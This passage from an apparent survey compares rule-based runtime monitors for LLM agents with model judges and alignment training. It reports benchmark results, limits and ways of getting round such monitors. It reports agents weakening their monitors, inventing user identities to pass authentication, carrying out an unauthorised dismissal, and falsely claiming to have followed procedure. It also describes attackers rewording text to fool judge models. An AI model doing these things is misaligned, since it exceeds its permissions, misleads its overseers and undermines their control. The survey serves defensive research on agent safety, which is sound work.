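The other main source of error, which more traces would not remove, is the Markov chain's assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. If an agent is in the hall while the stove is on, the chain assigns the same risk whether the agent has gone to answer the door or has finished cooking and forgotten the pan. The estimate averages the two situations, so it is too high for one and too low for the other. A developer can fix this by adding a predicate, such as "the agent still has a cooking step to do", but has to think of it first. The guarantee covers only how accurately ProbGuard has learned the chain's probabilities, and Wang and Wei acknowledge that it does not cover a poor choice of predicates.

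Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the assumption on their own traces, and a statistical test rejected it. A model that used only the current state predicted the next one correctly in 75.3% of cases, compared with 81.6% with two states of history and 83.6% with three. They still kept the simple version because a monitor with two states of history did no better. Both caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs.

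This is weak evidence that history doesn't matter, because the monitor also knows the agent's task type, which almost determines the outcome. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of 157 system-administration and debugging runs. Flagging every communication and data-handling run would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%), with false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). The Markov chain may have contributed very little to the headline result.

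The learned probabilities are also specific to one agent. Wang and Wei collect traces before deployment and do not update them afterwards, so an operator who switches to a newer model would be judging it by the old model's behaviour until someone records new runs.

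## How does rule enforcement compare with model-based guardrails and alignment training?

The owner of a bill-paying agent could enforce a $200 limit with a written rule, have a second language model review each payment, or rely on the agent's training to make it ask first.

| | Rule enforcement | Model-based guardrail | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it check? | The planned action and the recorded state, using predicates | Whatever text the judging model receives | Nothing while the agent runs; it changes what the agent tends to do |
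| Who can read the reason for a decision? | Anyone who can read the rule and the code behind its predicates | Anyone can read the judge's explanation, but it may not be the real reason | Anyone can read the agent's explanation, with the same doubt |
| What happens in a case nobody foresaw? | A default applies | The judge applies its general knowledge, rightly or wrongly | The agent does the same |
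| What does it guarantee? | The rule fires whenever its predicates are true, if the monitor sees the action | Nothing by itself, though testers can measure its error rate | Nothing, though testers can measure the tendency |

In AgentSpec, an action that matches no rule goes ahead. Some newer systems let the operator choose whether to allow such actions. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy language, embedded in the programming language Lean 4, in which every policy includes a default decision to allow or deny. Denying by default blocks dangerous actions that nobody listed, but it also blocks harmless ones. This default may suit a tool for bank transfers better than a coding agent.

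### ToolEmu, GuardAgent and the case for a judge

Some of Wang and colleagues' objections to ToolEmu don't apply to other model-based guardrails. ToolEmu can't stop an action because it only simulates actions in advance, but a model that reviews each action as the agent proposes it can block it just as a rule does. Manipulation is a more general worry, because an attacker may have written some of the text that the reviewing model reads. Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that an error rate measured on ordinary cases may not hold once an attacker can reword that text.

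GuardAgent generates guardrails automatically to enforce a safety policy. Wang and colleagues class it as a rule-based safeguard and object that someone has to implement it by hand for each agent. This objection also partly applies to AgentSpec, since someone has to write triggers and predicates for each new set of tools. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec rules caught essentially every attack that produced a forbidden action in the setting they were written for, and almost none in other settings. For example, a rule about posting to a Slack channel doesn't cover sending an email. A learned monitor that uses the model's internal activity transferred better, with detection scores of 0.85 to 0.96 in settings absent from its training data.

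The main argument for model judgement is that some requirements are too vague to express as a predicate. Ray gives the example of an assistant that sends email and money. A program can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by adding up the amounts. But enforcing a ban on emailing personal information to strangers requires recognising personal information, and any judge of that will sometimes be wrong.

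The number of requirements like this depends on the job. *PROBE* (2026) sets 20 policies for a flight-booking agent, and fixed predicates can check 16 of them, such as the passenger limit. During training, a language model helped judge the other four, including whether the customer explicitly confirmed a change. The researchers designed the policies and checks together, so a typical company's rules would probably be harder to check.

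*VIGIL* (2026) compared AgentSpec with a model judge on violations that often depended on earlier events, such as a skipped prerequisite. AgentSpec's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57.6%, and the judge's was 76.8%. Of the 72 violations, the judge missed 24 and VIGIL's own monitor, which tracks the whole run, missed 3. AgentSpec's predicates can also read the trace, so better rules might have narrowed the gap.

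### How reliably do trained models follow written policies?

Alignment training can influence an agent in situations that no rule mentions. In the AgentSpec experiment, the code agent refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files without any rule firing. The review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes two such training methods. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles. The other method has agents practise with tools in a sandbox and rewards them for handling benign, sensitive and malicious requests appropriately. Neither needs a complete list of forbidden commands. But principles can conflict, and the review notes that Constitutional AI cannot prove that a model complied with any particular one.

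The result is a tendency whose strength has to be measured. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks at fictional companies, each governed by its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests were ordinary, such as handling the day's unread email according to the handbook. Programs checked whether the agent had done what the handbook required and nothing it prohibited. A run passed only if it met every criterion.

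In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of runs. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 52.3% on the leaderboard published with *DAYJOB*, another Surge AI benchmark. These scores measure how well models, once trained, follow a policy they are given, but they don't isolate the effect of any one training method.

The failures also include required work left undone. About 72% of the criteria concern work the agent should have done, and allowing one failed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%. But Panavas and colleagues found that the missed criterion was often an important control. In one task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal, but a different person, a vice-president, ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run they examined. In one run, it looked for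 the written authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway. In another task, a laboratory result was one day too old to support an insurance request. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the result, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing hard controls outside the model. Both examples suit this well, because a predicate can compare a name with a list or one date with another. Other tasks in the benchmark suit it less well. In some, an email from the handbook's author legitimately changes the procedure, so a rule compiled from the handbook alone would enforce the old version.

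### Using them together

An operator can combine these methods. Training can reduce the number of bad actions an agent proposes, rules can block the ones that someone has defined precisely, and a model judge can handle questions that no predicate can answer. This combination is inferred from how the methods work, and Poskitt's papers don't propose it. They do connect rules with the model's own judgment in one way, since an AgentSpec rule can have the model re-examine its plan.

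An AgentSpec predicate is a Python function, so it could presumably call a classifier to decide whether an email contains personal information. The rule would then fire reliably whenever the classifier said yes, but the classifier could still miss some emails or flag the wrong ones. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests another way to combine written policy with model judgement. GPT-5.4 turns the policy into a checklist once, and a model uses the checklist to review each call that would change data. If the model blocks a call, it also advises the agent on what to do instead.

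### Tests and successors of AgentSpec

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, compared AgentSpec with their own system, Agent-C. They object that AgentSpec's rules cannot express conditions on the data that tools read and change, and that it offers no formal guarantee. One of their policies requires a shop's agent to identify a customer before opening an order. In simplified form, Agent-C's version is:

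∀t ( call(t) = open_order → ∃t′ < t ( call(t′) = find_user ∧ result(t′) = owner(order) ) )

Here ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". If the agent opens an order at any time t, then at some earlier time t′ it must have looked up the user who owns that order.

While the model is writing a tool call, Agent-C passes the call and the trace to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. If the call would violate the specification, Agent-C backs up and has the model write a different call. It can't do this with closed models such as GPT-5, because their developers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so it waits until the call is finished, rejects it if it violates the specification, and asks for another. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the specification, it will still satisfy it after any call that Agent-C allows.

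They tested the systems on customer service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark with written shop and airline policies, and on adversarial versions of those tasks. The agents used three open-weight Qwen3 models.

| Safeguard | Average conformance to policy | Shop tasks completed within policy (Qwen3-32B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 25.52% |
| DynaGuard, a model judge | 73.8% | 9.57% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.39% |
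| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% |

AgentSpec more than doubled conformance and helped agents complete more tasks. It also did better than the model judge, DynaGuard, which is the reverse of the VIGIL result, though DynaGuard is a small model with 8 billion parameters. But AgentSpec failed to enforce some restrictions, such as those on cancelling flights. Its rules fire whenever their predicates are true, so the remaining violations were probably cases that the rules didn't describe. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, and more expert users of AgentSpec might have covered more cases.

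The Agent-C researchers did not run AgentSpec with the stronger closed models, which averaged 80.56% with no safeguard. If they measured conformance against the same specifications that Agent-C enforces, its perfect score follows from their proof and doesn't show that the specifications were right. The completion figures are more informative because they use the benchmark's own test of success.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) go further in tracking where information came from. Their system, FORGE, can compile a written policy into rules in Datalog, a logic-based database query language. It records which messages, files and results may have influenced each action. For example, FORGE allows an email that draws on a public document but blocks an email to an outsider that depends on both a secret file and an untrusted document.

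FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions. But it also cut the completion rate for tasks without an attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. In customer service, where the policies were more specific, FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for shop tasks.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, also check planned tool calls with a solver. A language model helps people translate the policy into logical constraints, and the system blocks calls that violate those constraints. The researchers report fewer violations and about the same task accuracy.

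These gains are not guaranteed. *The Verifier Tax* found that safeguards could intercept up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but agents still rarely completed tasks safely. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the safe completion rate was below 5% in most settings, partly because agents invented user identities to get past authentication checks. The study used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. FORGE's results with stronger models suggest that a capable agent can often recover from a block and finish the task properly.

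### The limits of written rules

A rule may state the wrong requirement. If a policy permits an unsafe action, FORGE will permit it too, as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge. The best defense of written rules is that people can inspect them before an accident and programs can search them for contradictions. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes extracting candidate rules from successful and failed runs, documentation and human feedback, then having people review them. This could uncover a forgotten requirement, though it wouldn't settle a disagreement about what the policy should be.

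Translating a sound requirement into formal language can introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark of planning problems, only 24.8% of translations by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 34.2% of those by the best fine-tuned model had the right meaning. The benchmark did not test safety rules. 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax, so a program would have accepted many that meant the wrong thing. Some of the AgentSpec rules written by o1 also had valid syntax but the wrong meaning.

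Newer models may translate policies much better. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop policy for Agent-C, the agent achieved the same conformance and completion rates as with hand-written specifications. That result covers only one policy, and testing a translation requires a separate standard to compare it against. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, uses hand-written reference rules separate from the compiled ones. Its developers added two of those rules after an audit, so the reference set was incomplete at first.

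Predicates can only use information that the monitor receives. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec with three rules, covering file deletion, outgoing data and access to system files. The failures included agents that drifted from their role or rewrote their goal, which those rules could not detect. Developers can connect more data sources, as Agent-C does when it looks up who owns an order. But a predicate that checks whether an agent has drifted from its role would probably need a model to evaluate it.

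Some requirements can't be enforced by checking each action before it happens. Ray's example is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Before a payment, the monitor can't check whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking the payment would stop agents that were going to comply, but allowing it lets the money go before any confirmation is sent. The requirement is never definitely broken afterwards, because the confirmation could still come.

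The usual remedy is to change the requirement. An operator could require confirmation before payment, or forbid the agent to finish its task while a payment is unconfirmed. AgentSpec could probably express the second rule because it has a trigger for the end of a task, although Poskitt's papers don't discuss this example. Even with that rule, an agent that crashed after paying would leave the payment unconfirmed.

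Finally, the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them safe. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the monitor is protected from such interference, and they exclude policies that let an agent alter the monitor or its rules. An operator can help protect the monitor by running it under a separate account. FORGE can also add a password to a web request after approving it, so the agent never needs to hold the password. AgentSpec hooks into the program that runs the agent, which suggests that a coding agent able to edit that program could disable the rules.

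### Three things called a guarantee

An AgentSpec rule that ends in `stop` always fires when its predicates evaluate to true, however badly the model behaves. But this guarantee doesn't help if a predicate returns the wrong result, for example by classifying an unrelated person named Bob as family.

ProbGuard's theorem bounds the error in a learned probability, but Wang and Wei collected too few traces for the bound to apply. Statistical guarantees have another problem, according to Ray, because runs recorded without a safeguard may not show how an agent will behave with one. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

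Researchers sometimes call success rates guarantees too. Wang and colleagues use the phrase "strong safety guarantees" in their abstract, directly after reporting such rates. One is AgentSpec's perfect result in eight driving scenarios, which doesn't guarantee success in any other scenario.
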